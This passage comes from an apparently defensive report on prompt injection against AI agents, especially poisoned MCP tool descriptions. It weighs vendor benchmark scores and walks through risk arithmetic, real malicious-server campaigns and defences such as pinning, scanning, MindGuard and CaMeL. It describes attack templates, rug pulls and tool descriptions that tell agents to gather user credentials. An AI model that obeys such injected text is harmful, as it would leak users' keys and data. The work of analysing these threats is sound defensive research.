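The models' ranking also changed. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one. Sonnet 5 did best against both attackers with the probes off, but Fable 5.1 did best against the newer attacker with the probes on.

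Gray Swan's benchmark shows a smaller version of the same effect. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July results, in which attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the September card, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the coding attackers, because the September tests also included the switch to older models for the first time. Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5% in July, so the switch could explain part of the rise, although Anthropic found no such effect for the two Fable models.

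Two Gemini models took the top two places in the December tracker, at 2.3% and 2.5%, ahead of the Claude models, whereas Fable 5.1 had scored 1.0% in September. Gray Swan may have changed the attacks again by adding harder ones, or the Claude models in the tracker may have been less resistant than Fable 5.1. Either way, the September and December scores should not be treated as results from the same test.

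The choice of attacks can change which kind of work looks more dangerous. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use, where attackers had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. Shade gave the opposite result, with 0.07% of attempts succeeding in computer use and 56.87% in coding. Neither result shows that one setting is inherently safer, because Gray Swan's stronger attacks were in computer use and Shade's were in coding.

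The competition data help explain why the choice of attacks matters so much. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them on all the others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test set made up mostly of attacks that worked on weak models therefore makes strong models look more robust than they are. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that most of their attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models.

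Which attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each of tool use, coding and computer use. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful command to a harmless one, appeared on more than one list. Across the whole contest, the most successful strategy was writing text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Testers had switched off thinking for most of the models, so it is unclear whether this strategy would work as well on models that reason before acting.

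Some attacks, however, work across many scenarios and models. One template presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so the injected text looks like a command from whoever runs the system. With only small changes in wording, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter has since warned that attackers use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

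Researchers had recognised the weakness of fixed attack sets before these tests. Designers usually test a defence on existing attacks, but attackers can then study the defence and respond. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), mentioned in connection with Meta's Rule of Two, showed that adaptive attackers could get past 12 published defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attackers can easily defeat defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Anthropic cites the same study when it warns that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

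Fixed sets of attacks are still useful because they take few resources to run, show when a model has become worse, and let testers try the same attacks on every model. A high attack success rate shows that attacks anyone could reuse already work, which is more informative than a low rate, since that shows only that the model resists the attacks in the set.

Mistakes in running a test can also make its results misleading. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The September card has corrected figures, but earlier cards' comparisons of those models with thinking on and off are unreliable.

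### Where the testers put the attacks

None of the tests described here lists tool metadata as an injection point. The table separates the documents that list injection points from those that don't. For models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Moonshot, it covers only Gray Swan's tests.

| Developer and test | Where the attack text was | Was tool metadata an injection point? | Was an uninvoked component? |
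|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models in the contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | Tool results; code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes; sidebars and advertisements | Not among the places listed | Not in the tool-use scenarios; otherwise not stated |
| Anthropic: Gray Swan benchmark | Scenarios based on the contests; exact places not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Shade, coding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
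| Anthropic: Shade, computer use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: browser | Web content that the model sees in screenshots or page reads | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Meta: Gray Swan benchmark, July (Schneier) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Nvidia and Moonshot: Gray Swan tracker (iAfrica, Fakti.bg) | Content that the model processes | Not stated | Not stated |

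"Not stated" means that some scenarios may have included a poisoned description. In the contest's tool-use scenarios, however, the attack was always in something a tool had returned, so the agent had already called the tool. Participants could not read the full tool definitions or change them.

Anthropic similarly describes its probes as inspecting tool results. The card does not specify whether the probes also inspect tool definitions, such as the currency converter's.

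## What a vendor's score says about a source it did not test

Suppose an organisation's agent reads email and also loads the description of a third party's currency converter tool. The model's developer may have published a score for attacks in emails and web pages, but probably none for attacks in tool descriptions. The organisation still has to decide how much risk the converter adds, and the published score is only part of the information it needs.

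### Three factors for each source

The harm to expect from a source depends on how often hostile text from it enters the context, how often the agent follows that text once it is there, and how much damage the agent's permissions then allow. Multiplying the three for each source and adding up the results gives a rough total:

expected harm = Σ (chance of loading × chance of following × harm if followed)

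The sum covers every source whose text can load, including tools the agent never calls. A vendor's test estimates the middle factor for the sources the testers used. Testers usually set the first factor to 1 by making sure the agent reads the attack. The third factor depends on what the deployer has connected.

The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions a month. The agent reads a hostile email in 1% of them, and 0.1% of those emails hijack it. That makes 100 hostile emails and 0.1 expected hijacks a month, or about one hijack every ten months.

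The same agent is connected to the converter. Each month there is a 1% chance that the converter's server becomes malicious, because its developer starts using it for attacks or someone else takes over the account. The host loads the converter's description in every session, so a malicious server exposes all 10,000 sessions that month.

| Source | Sessions exposed | Chance that the agent follows the text | Hijacks in a hostile month | Expected hijacks per month |
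|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 100 every month | 0.1% | Does not apply | 0.1 |
| Converter | 10,000 in a hostile month, otherwise none | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Converter | Same | 5% | 500 | 5 |
| Converter | Same | 40% | 4,000 | 40 |

The converter adds as much risk as the email does if the email score also applies to descriptions, but it could add 400 times as much if the score doesn't. The 40% rate is high but plausible, since Shaikh and Montaruli measured higher rates for the weakest models in their July 2026 tests.

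The averages also don't show when hijacks happen. The email causes at least one hijack in about one month out of ten. The converter causes none in 99 months out of 100, and all of its hijacks fall in the remaining month. The chance of a hostile month within a year is about 11%, so an organisation that judges the converter by its first year of incident reports will most likely conclude that it is harmless.

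The figure of 4,000 applies only if the server turns hostile on the first day of the month, nobody notices until the end, and the hidden instruction affects every session. If someone notices after a day, the figure falls to about 130. If the instruction concerns outgoing email and only one session in five sends any, it falls to 800. A host that loads tool definitions on demand would also reduce it, by an amount that depends on how often searches return the description.

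Assessing the third factor usually requires looking beyond the hostile server itself. *Parasites in the Toolchain* covers 1,360 MCP servers, of which 121 had a tool that brings in outside text, 149 had one that reads private data and 89 had one that sends data over the network. Only two servers had all three. An attacker who controls one server's description will therefore usually need other servers' tools to steal anything, so the harm depends on which other servers the organisation has connected.

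The sum is still a simplification. It treats each hijack as new damage, which is about right for fraudulent payments but wrong for a mailbox the attacker has already copied. It also leaves out attacks split between sources, such as the one Chen and colleagues built from a skill, a tool description and an email.

### Harsh tests of one source, no tests of another

Vendors' tests can make a source look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts when it used a browser without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, this was the highest prompt injection rate any frontier developer published that spring. But the agent encountered an attack in every attempt. If a deployer's agent encountered an equally effective attack once in 1,000 sessions, it would be hijacked about once in 3,200 sessions.

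Giving the attacker 200 attempts has a similar effect, since a real attacker might send one email and give up. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments, but add that even a low rate matters for an agent that handles thousands of outside inputs a day.

A vendor's scores may overstate the real risk, but at most for the sources the testers used. If a test overstates how often an agent meets hostile web pages, the deployer can lower the estimate for web pages. That adjustment gives no information about how the agent treats a tool description.

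In normal use, a hostile server also comes close to having certain exposure and many attempts. If its description loads in every session, ten thousand sessions give its operator ten thousand attempts, and the operator can reword the description between them and watch for stolen messages to arrive. Anthropic expects repeated attempts to risk detection, but that risk is smaller here because an agent that ignores a poisoned description does what the user asked, which leaves nothing unusual in a log of tool calls.

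VentureBeat's comparison shows how patchy the published results were in spring 2026. Anthropic reported on four kinds of agent environment. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and the tests used attacks OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Google published no rate for Gemini 3. Meta reported that its protective software reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark.

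AgentDojo's attacks are in data that tools return. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) lists injection points from its tool-use tasks, such as a restaurant review, a calendar invitation, a landlord's notice and the memo field of a bank transfer. A deployer could read Meta's 1.75% as a general result without learning that the benchmark leaves out tool descriptions.

VentureBeat advises treating a surface with no published rate as untested. The chance that an agent follows an instruction injected there is unknown, and a deployer who leaves the surface out of the sum in effect sets that chance to zero.

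### What zero failures can establish

A published attack success rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, even for a source the vendor tested. In Anthropic's September tests, no browser attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios when the product's strongest safeguards were on.

Suppose that the agent would fail in a share *p* of all scenarios of this kind, and that the 110 are independent draws from them. The chance of seeing no failure at all is then (1 − *p*)^110. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be about 33%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

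(1 − *p*)^110 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 2.7%

Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation. By this rule, testers would have to run about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure to establish a rate below 0.1%, the figure for email in the invented example.

Anthropic made ten attempts in each of the 110 scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario share a web page and a task, so they are far from independent, and dividing three by all 1,100 attempts would understate the limit, at about 0.3%. The scenarios may also resemble one another. If the 110 amounted to only 20 distinct situations, the limit would rise to about 14%.

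The calculation also assumes that the testers drew the scenarios at random from the situations a deployer cares about, but Anthropic selected the scenarios and reused older attacks. These were high-quality attacks, so they were probably harder to resist than most attacks an agent meets on the web, but nobody had adapted them to the safeguards. The 2.7% limit therefore applies only to scenarios chosen in the same way, and a deployer can't tell whether the rate on its own web pages is higher or lower.

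The July result that The Decoder described as a possible solution had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Under the same assumptions, that allows a success rate of up to 2.3%. As far as anyone outside the company knows, no scenarios tested tool descriptions, so the formula excludes no value of *p* for that source.

### The case for carry-over

A deployer could fill this gap by assuming that a model that resists injected instructions in one source will resist them in another. This is fairly reasonable, because the same model reads both emails and tool descriptions, with no separate part for each. If the weakness is a general readiness to follow instructions, training that reduces it should help with every source.

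Some attacks, such as the simulation template from Gray Swan's contest, work in many places with hardly any changes. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. They also found that a model's family, and presumably its developer's training methods, predicted its robustness better than its general ability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

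*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that resistance to injections carries over from one source to another. The researchers trained a classifier on harmful requests about hacking, with injections added to the user's messages to make it give the wrong label. After training, the classifier also resisted similar injections in an AI's messages, in transcripts from a different domain. The improvement depended somewhat on a training setting.

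This shows that robustness in one part of the context can carry over to another. The converter's case is still fairly different, because a classifier only has to judge the text it reads, while an agent is supposed to follow some of it, including tool descriptions.

In the newest tests of poisoned descriptions, by Shaikh and Montaruli, recent Claude models did best, and they also do well on Gray Swan's benchmark. A developer's general record therefore seems to be a rough guide to how its models will handle an untested source. These results don't establish whether the score itself would be similar for that source.

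### The case against it

*GitInject* (2026) tests AI agents that work inside automated software pipelines. One of its experiments used two attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Anthropic's tool for using Claude Code on GitHub. One attack aimed to make the agent approve a code change, and the other to make it leak an access token. The experiment tested each attack in both the project's CLAUDE.md file, which the agent loads as instructions, and the description of a proposed change, which it reads as material to review.

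Another model then wrote ten paraphrases of each attack for each place. All 20 runs with the text in CLAUDE.md succeeded, and all 20 with the text in the description of the proposed change failed. By the same arithmetic as before, ten failures in ten runs for each attack still allow a true success rate of up to 26%, and ten successes allow one as low as 74%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap even with so few runs. A vendor that had tested only the descriptions of proposed changes would have reported a 0% success rate for attacks that worked every time from CLAUDE.md.

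The experiment covers one workflow, two attacks and a model from 2025. An agent also has more reason to follow an instruction file than a tool description, which is only supposed to explain its own tool. Agents may still treat tool descriptions as more authoritative than tool results because of where the descriptions appear in the context, although Li and Gao's poisoned error messages succeeded more often than their poisoned descriptions.

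*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests the same models against attacks in tool outputs and in tool descriptions. In nearly half of all pairs of models, the one that did better on outputs did worse on descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would switch order. So a buyer who chooses between two models by their scores on tool outputs has only slightly better than even odds of getting the better one for tool descriptions.

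Some of those swaps presumably involve models with almost equal scores, whose order could change by chance. The paper also covers only one main family of attacks. It doesn't support the opposite rule, that descriptions are always the more dangerous source, because a few models account for most of the difference in average success rates.

One of its results is more encouraging for deployers. The source that was riskier for a given model often stayed riskier on kinds of task the experimenters had not used before. On this evidence, robustness carries over between tasks better than between sources, so an organisation that tests its model against poisoned descriptions on office tasks may also learn something about how the model would do on coding tasks.

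Scores vary a good deal even among the sources that vendors test. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded in a browser and 7.03% in coding, while Shaikh and Montaruli measured 1.5% for poisoned descriptions. Different attackers produced the three Opus figures, so the source may not explain all of the difference. Still, a deployer who had only one of those figures could not have guessed the others.

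Part of the variation comes from which model handles the session, rather than how a model reads text. Anthropic found that 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 came in sessions where a safety classifier had switched the work to an older model. A poisoned tool description might trigger that switch more or less often than a web page does, and the published results don't show which.

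Safeguards may carry over to an untested source less well than the model's own resistance does. If Anthropic's probes inspect only tool results, the improvement they make to a score doesn't apply to attacks in a tool description, although the tool-call classifier could still catch the harmful action.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 19 models through 41,824 attacks, found that classifiers built to keep chat conversations safe did poorly on malicious text in an agent's environment. Greater capability did not by itself make a model robust, so a deployer can't rely on choosing the most capable model for protection.

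Given the arguments for carry-over, a model whose developer trained it hard against prompt injection probably resists poisoned descriptions better than a careless competitor's model. But those arguments don't justify copying the 0.1% from the email row of the table to the converter's row. Until someone tests the model against poisoned descriptions, the converter's entry should be a wide range, given current evidence.

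### How often servers turn hostile

The first factor is even harder to determine. Li and Gao searched the tool descriptions of about 31,000 listed servers in mid-2025 and found suspicious text in 18, or about one in 1,700. When they checked these by hand, most were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five others contained ordinary instructions to use another tool. One email server, for example, had a note marked "Important" about using a second tool to remove a message from the inbox.

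Openly poisoned descriptions were therefore very rare in public listings at the time. The search would have missed subtler ones, such as an ordinary sentence about where to send outgoing invoices, because it looked for variations on "ignore previous instructions" and for labels meant to draw attention. Li and Gao also examined published code, which can differ from what a remote server runs.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much higher figure from July 2026, when an audit of 414 live servers listed 47 of them, or 11%, under tool poisoning. This doesn't show that 11% of servers are malicious, because an audit finding is not proof of intent and, as Li and Gao's hand check shows, a harmless description can easily look like an attack. The gap between 0.06% and 11% probably comes more from what each project counted than from a change in the servers.

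Both are also snapshots, but the calculation requires the chance that a server the organisation already uses will turn hostile in a given month. The set of live servers changed quickly. Of 464 that the July audit team had confirmed in one run, 193 were missing three days later. Some may only have been offline temporarily, but an approval based on last week's check may apply to a server that no longer exists.

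Researchers have more reliable counts of listings that could be taken over than of actual takeovers. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts. Anyone can register those account names after 90 days. Including the renamed accounts mentioned earlier, 516 listings were open to hijacking, about 1% of those in the four registries concerned. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens in published configuration examples, and five of the tokens still worked. An attacker could have used one of those five to rewrite the owner's server directly.

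OX Security studied 15,465 listed servers at 5,095 web addresses and described the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article it contributed to The Hacker News. About 2.3% of the addresses no longer worked, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent still configured to use the old server. OX sells security products, but anyone can check this finding by looking up the domains.

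### Hostile servers found in 2026

Several real cases came to light in 2026, and most did not depend on manipulating a model. In late November the security firm Apiiro reported on fake MCP servers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) explains that the malware ran as soon as the agent started the server, before the first tool call. It then replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers'. Those addresses had received about $49,900, though Apiiro did not establish how much came from victims.

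The attackers had also manipulated GitHub's search, and one of their projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly run. This is a reason to distrust rates calculated per listing, because a handful of malicious servers among thousands can reach many users if they rank high in search results.

In October, Elastic Security Labs described a similar scheme in which a fake start-up programme called Apex offered a coding agent and an MCP server to cryptocurrency companies. According to KIberblick's *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (2026), the coding agent was a copy of a genuine one with 12 of its 1,363 files changed or added. The copy sent every model request through the attackers' server, which received the user's prompts and any file the agent read.

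Other attackers exploited components that people already trusted, as in the converter example. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that someone published three malicious versions of a memory plugin for the assistant OpenClaw, probably from a developer's stolen account. The malware ran when OpenClaw started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times.

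Only one of these campaigns clearly used poisoned tools. In February the security firm Socket found at least 19 malicious packages, some with names like "claud-code" that a developer might type by mistake. *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the packages added a hostile MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other applications. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each containing instructions for the agent to collect the user's keys and passwords in a folder for later theft. The malware could already run code on the machine, so its makers may have hoped that a trusted agent reading them would attract less attention.

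A risk estimate for a server that runs on the user's machine therefore needs two parts. The first covers the server's text, where the model's resistance to injection matters. The second covers the server's code, where the chance that the machine follows the instructions is effectively 1 and no prompt injection score applies. A remote server runs no code on the user's machine, so the larger concerns are its text and any data the agent sends it.

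This evidence doesn't give a monthly rate, but it suggests that the example's 1% is too high for an average server. If 10,000 servers were in use, 1% a month would mean 100 new hostile ones every month, while published reports describe a few campaigns a year. Many cases must go unnoticed, but probably not enough to make up the difference. An organisation's own clean record would not settle the question, because twenty servers used for a year without an incident are still consistent with a rate of about 1.2% a month.

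If the converter's chance of turning hostile is a hundred times lower, at 0.01% a month, its expected hijacks fall to between 0.001 and 0.4. The upper end is still four times the email figure. If the agent follows the description 40% of the time, the converter is as risky as the email when its chance of turning hostile is one in 40,000 a month. No published survey comes close to measuring a rate that low.

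## Controls on connected components and what each one stops

Nobody knows how often a trusted server becomes malicious, so a deployer needs controls that limit the damage when one does. These controls can act before the organisation connects a component, when the host loads the component's text, while the model selects an action, or when the agent makes a call.

The table compares the controls against three attacks. In the first, a tool's description is already malicious when the organisation approves it. In the second, someone changes the description after approval. In the third, an injection elsewhere, such as in an email, makes the agent use a harmless tool that the task did not need. Most entries are based on how the control works rather than on tests.

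| Control | What it examines | Description malicious at approval | Description changed later | Harmless unused tool misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Publisher, code and text | Stops it if the reviewer notices | Misses it | Helps if the reviewer considers what the tool could do |
| Signed manifest | Who published the text | Misses it | Stops changes by anyone without the publisher's key | Misses it |
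| Disconnection | Whether the task needs the component | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Pinning | Whether the text matches the approved version | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| Scanning | The text itself | Stops some | Stops some, if the host scans again | Misses it |
| MindGuard | What influenced a call | Stopped most in tests on small models | Same | Outside its design |
| Intent-based authorization | The request, the call and its arguments | Stops calls that exceed the request | Same | Stops calls that exceed the request |
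| Confirmation | The call as displayed | Depends on the person | Same | Depends on the person, but an unexpected tool is easier to notice |
| CaMeL | Where the plan's values came from | Misses it if the planner reads the description | Same | Stops it |

### Before the organisation connects a component

To vet a server, a reviewer checks its publisher, its code and the text it sends to the model before deciding whether to connect it. Vetting can stop malware like that in the fake cryptocurrency servers, which no check on the model's behavior would have caught.

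An approval becomes less reliable over time because a tool can turn malicious after it is approved. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) uses this attack, called a rug pull, as its example. A registry can inspect only the text and interface that a developer submits, so the tool passes inspection and the host has to catch it later.

A signed manifest is a list of a server's tools with a cryptographic signature that lets the host check who published the list and whether anyone has altered it since. In the currency converter example, a signature stops someone who takes over the developer's account but doesn't have the signing key. It doesn't stop the developer from signing a poisoned description. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools doesn't list a signature as part of a tool definition, so the signature has to come from a registry or package system. Requiring signatures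 also rules out every server whose developer doesn't sign.

Disconnecting a component that the task does not need is the most dependable of these controls, because it does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. In the earlier invented example, the converter loaded in all 10,000 sessions a month and added five expected hijacks if the agent followed hostile text 5% of the time. If only 2% of sessions involve foreign currency and the organisation connects the converter only for those, it loads in 200 sessions and the expected hijacks fall to 0.1 a month, the same as for email.

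Disconnecting a harmless tool also prevents an attacker from misusing it. Without the web page reader, the invoice assistant complies with Meta's Rule of Two again. However, someone has to reconnect the tool when a task needs it, and people who find that tedious will leave everything connected. A separate configuration for each job would help. Disconnecting a component also does not delete anything the agent has already saved from the component's text, such as a memory note.

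### When the host loads the text

To pin a tool description, the host computes a hash of the approved text, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. The host recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the definition. If the two hashes differ, it withholds the tool and shows someone the old and new text. The hash should cover everything the model might read, including parameter descriptions and the server's instructions.

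Pinning the description stops the converter's developer from adding a rule about outgoing email after months of good behavior, and the host does not have to judge what the new text means. Pinning does not protect against a description that was malicious from the start, or detect a change in the server's code when the description stays the same.

The amount of review work depends on how often honest developers edit their descriptions. If 200 employees each get a notice for every edit, most will probably approve it without reading it. One administrator could review each change for everybody instead. None of the eleven frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli inspected compares descriptions in this way, so the deployer may need a separate program. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe one that includes pinning, MCP-Scan from Invariant Labs.

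MCP-Scan, another scanner, reads tool metadata and flags text that looks like an attack. Cisco's scanner uses both fixed patterns and a language model. MCP-Guard first checks for obvious patterns, then runs a trained classifier, and sends only the doubtful cases to a language model, which saves time and money.

Scanning can catch a description that was poisoned before approval, which pinning can't. But it can also flag harmless descriptions, because they contain instructions too. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of poisoned descriptions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless servers. If one server in 1,700 is poisoned, roughly the share Li and Gao found suspicious, scanning 17,000 servers produces nine correct alarms and about 170 false ones. Checking them all would be a lot of work for a public registry. An organisation with 30 servers would seldom see a false alarm, so it has little reason not to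 scan.

A scanner also covers only the text that someone gives it. Skills, instruction files and server instructions need the same treatment as tool descriptions.

A simpler measure at this stage is to distinguish tools that share a name. In Li and Gao's test, a shared name led Cursor to run the wrong server's tool. The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for example by prefixing each name with a server identifier. It advises against using the name a server gives itself, because two servers can use the same name.

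### While the model decides

A log of calls doesn't record why the agent chose a recipient. MindGuard tries to infer the reason from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped build the MCPTox benchmark, based the method on a pattern they describe in *MINDGUARD*. In normal calls, the model's attention was mostly on the user's request and the description of the tool it called. When a poisoned description had steered the call, there was also strong attention on a tool the model had not called.

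MindGuard measures this separately for the tool's name and for the arguments. It first removes tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It then adds up the squared attention scores between each part of the context and the call, which gives each part a weight *w*. For every tool the model did not call, it computes a ratio:

ratio = *w*(uncalled tool) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool's description))

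If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. In the invoice example, suppose the weights behind the recipient's address are 0.5 for the converter, 0.2 for the user's request and 0.1 for the email tool's description. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7. In an ordinary call, the converter's weight might be 0.02 and the other two might total 0.8, giving a ratio of 0.025.

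Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on small open models using poisoned calls from MCPTox. The threshold determines the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8b with reasoning off.

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms, poisoned tool present but without effect | False alarms, no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
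| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The false alarms in the third column do little harm, because the context did contain a poisoned description and the deployer would want to know about it. False alarms in the last column matter more. The zero there comes from 479 clean calls, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 false alarms in 10,000 calls. The 91.2% is also imprecise, because it is based on only 68 poisoned calls, of which 62 were caught.

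When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95% of the time on every model. It added less than a second to each call and used no extra tokens. It balanced detection and false alarms better than the four other detectors it was compared with, one of which was a language model that judged the text.

Most deployers can't run MindGuard because it needs the model's attention weights, which companies that offer models over the internet don't normally provide. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for those companies, but also for organisations that run open models themselves. They acknowledge that attention doesn't strictly cause the model's choice, and that they argue only informally that MindGuard resists adaptive attackers.

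The ratio also covers only uncalled tools, so it leaves out instruction files, stored memories and malicious emails that the agent has fetched. MindGuard might raise false alarms on benign servers whose descriptions refer to one another, such as those Shaikh and Montaruli found recommending a neighbouring tool. Deployers can rely on the developers' own probes and tool-call classifiers without access to the model's internals, but they have to accept whatever coverage those controls provide.

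### When the agent makes a call

Fixed permissions are the simplest check on the call itself. A rule that the agent may send mail only to addresses in the company's directory would block the converter's attack, whatever the model had read. It would not stop an attack that complies with the rule, such as one that sends the payroll file to the wrong colleague. It would also prevent the agent from writing to a new customer without help.

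Some rules depend on labels in the tool metadata, such as a rule that lets tools labelled read-only run without approval. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, clients must not trust these labels unless they trust the server, so an organisation that wants such rules should label the tools itself.

Fixed permissions have to allow everything the agent might do in any task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that narrows these permissions for each request. The gateway reads the user's own message and issues a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the request justifies and limits such as which records or what amount. It hides tools that perform other kinds of action, then checks each call and its arguments against the certificate. Attachments, memories and tool descriptions can't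 add anything to the certificate, and the certificate can't grant a permission the agent didn't already have.

If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the agent doesn't see the tool for exporting them in bulk. If an attachment contains an instruction to export everything, the export would fail even if the agent tried to call that tool by name. If a user asks to delete one duplicate record, the certificate covers only that record, and the deletion still goes through an extra check.

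Hiding tools therefore works well against misuse of powerful tools that the task doesn't need. The gateway may not hide a poisoned currency converter, because it filters tools by what they do, and converting currency is harmless. The check on arguments would then have to catch the changed email address. The request "Send the invoice to the accountant" contains no address, so the gateway needs a trusted directory to look it up in.

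In a small scripted test, Zhu and Wang tried tool hiding and the argument check separately. No unsafe actions went through with the argument check alone, but with hiding alone they did in two of seven attack or ambiguous tasks, because a tool that the request justified could still receive the wrong arguments.

In a larger scripted test of 176 tasks, the certificates reduced the rate of unsafe exposure or acceptance from 100% to zero. That overstates their benefit, because the measure counts a task as unsafe whenever a dangerous tool is visible, even if the agent never uses it. The older controls had already prevented every unsafe action in those tasks. About 43% of the harmless tasks finished without a person's help both with and without the certificates. The certificates reduced the share sent to a person for review from 57% to 43%, and in the remaining 14% the system asked the user to clarify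 the request.

In 306 trials with real models, the agents completed no unsafe action. They did draft unsafe actions in 9% to 27% of the attack and mismatch tasks, and a reviewer would have to reject those drafts. Stricter certificates would have prevented the drafts but made the agents substantially less useful. Judging from the percentages, each model probably faced about 11 such tasks, with three runs of each. If so, finding no completed unsafe actions is still compatible with agents completing them in up to 24% of similar tasks. Zhu and Wang also wrote the tasks and the reference certificates, so the results may not hold for the vaguer requests that people make at work.

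A person asked to confirm a call sees whatever the host displays about it. Confirmation works best when the agent calls an unexpected tool, and worst when only one value in an expected call is wrong. A host could help by highlighting values that do not appear in the user's request, such as an unfamiliar address. The legitimate server can also ask for confirmation. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July revision, the database company Supabase says it plans to have its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. The server that is about to act writes this question, so a poisoned description elsewhere has less influence over its wording.

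If more than half of all harmless tasks went to review, as in the 176-task test before certificates, reviewers would soon stop reading closely.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Information-flow control tracks where each piece of data came from and limits where it may go. A typical rule is that an email's recipient address must come from the user. Software can enforce this rule without judging whether any text is malicious, as long as it labels each value's origin correctly.

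CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds an agent around this idea. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan, such as finding an invoice in the mailbox and sending it to the accountant. A second model reads the emails but cannot call tools. The surrounding program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules before making it. A calendar invitation with instructions to download and run code, as in LayerX's demonstration, can't add that step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the invitation.

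The planning model in CaMeL must read tool descriptions to know what the tools do. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a poisoned description leads the planner to write the attacker's email address into the plan. CaMeL treats anything the planner writes as coming from the user, so the address satisfies the rule about recipients and CaMeL sends the email. Wang and colleagues argue that two related designs, IsolateGPT and PFI, have the same weakness. Their case against CaMeL is an argument from its design, and they left it out of their measured comparison. They propose adding MindGuard to trace where the planner got the address.

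Labelling the descriptions as untrusted would not be enough on its own, because the planner reads all of them. Everything in its plan would carry the label, and the rules would block nearly every action. The organisation could instead write the tool descriptions itself and never show the planner the servers' versions. That is feasible for ten tools that rarely change, but probably not for several hundred.

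These designs also make some requests impossible. The planner can't decide in advance how to "take care of" a calendar it isn't allowed to read, so the user has to say what should happen.

### Where existing defences are thin

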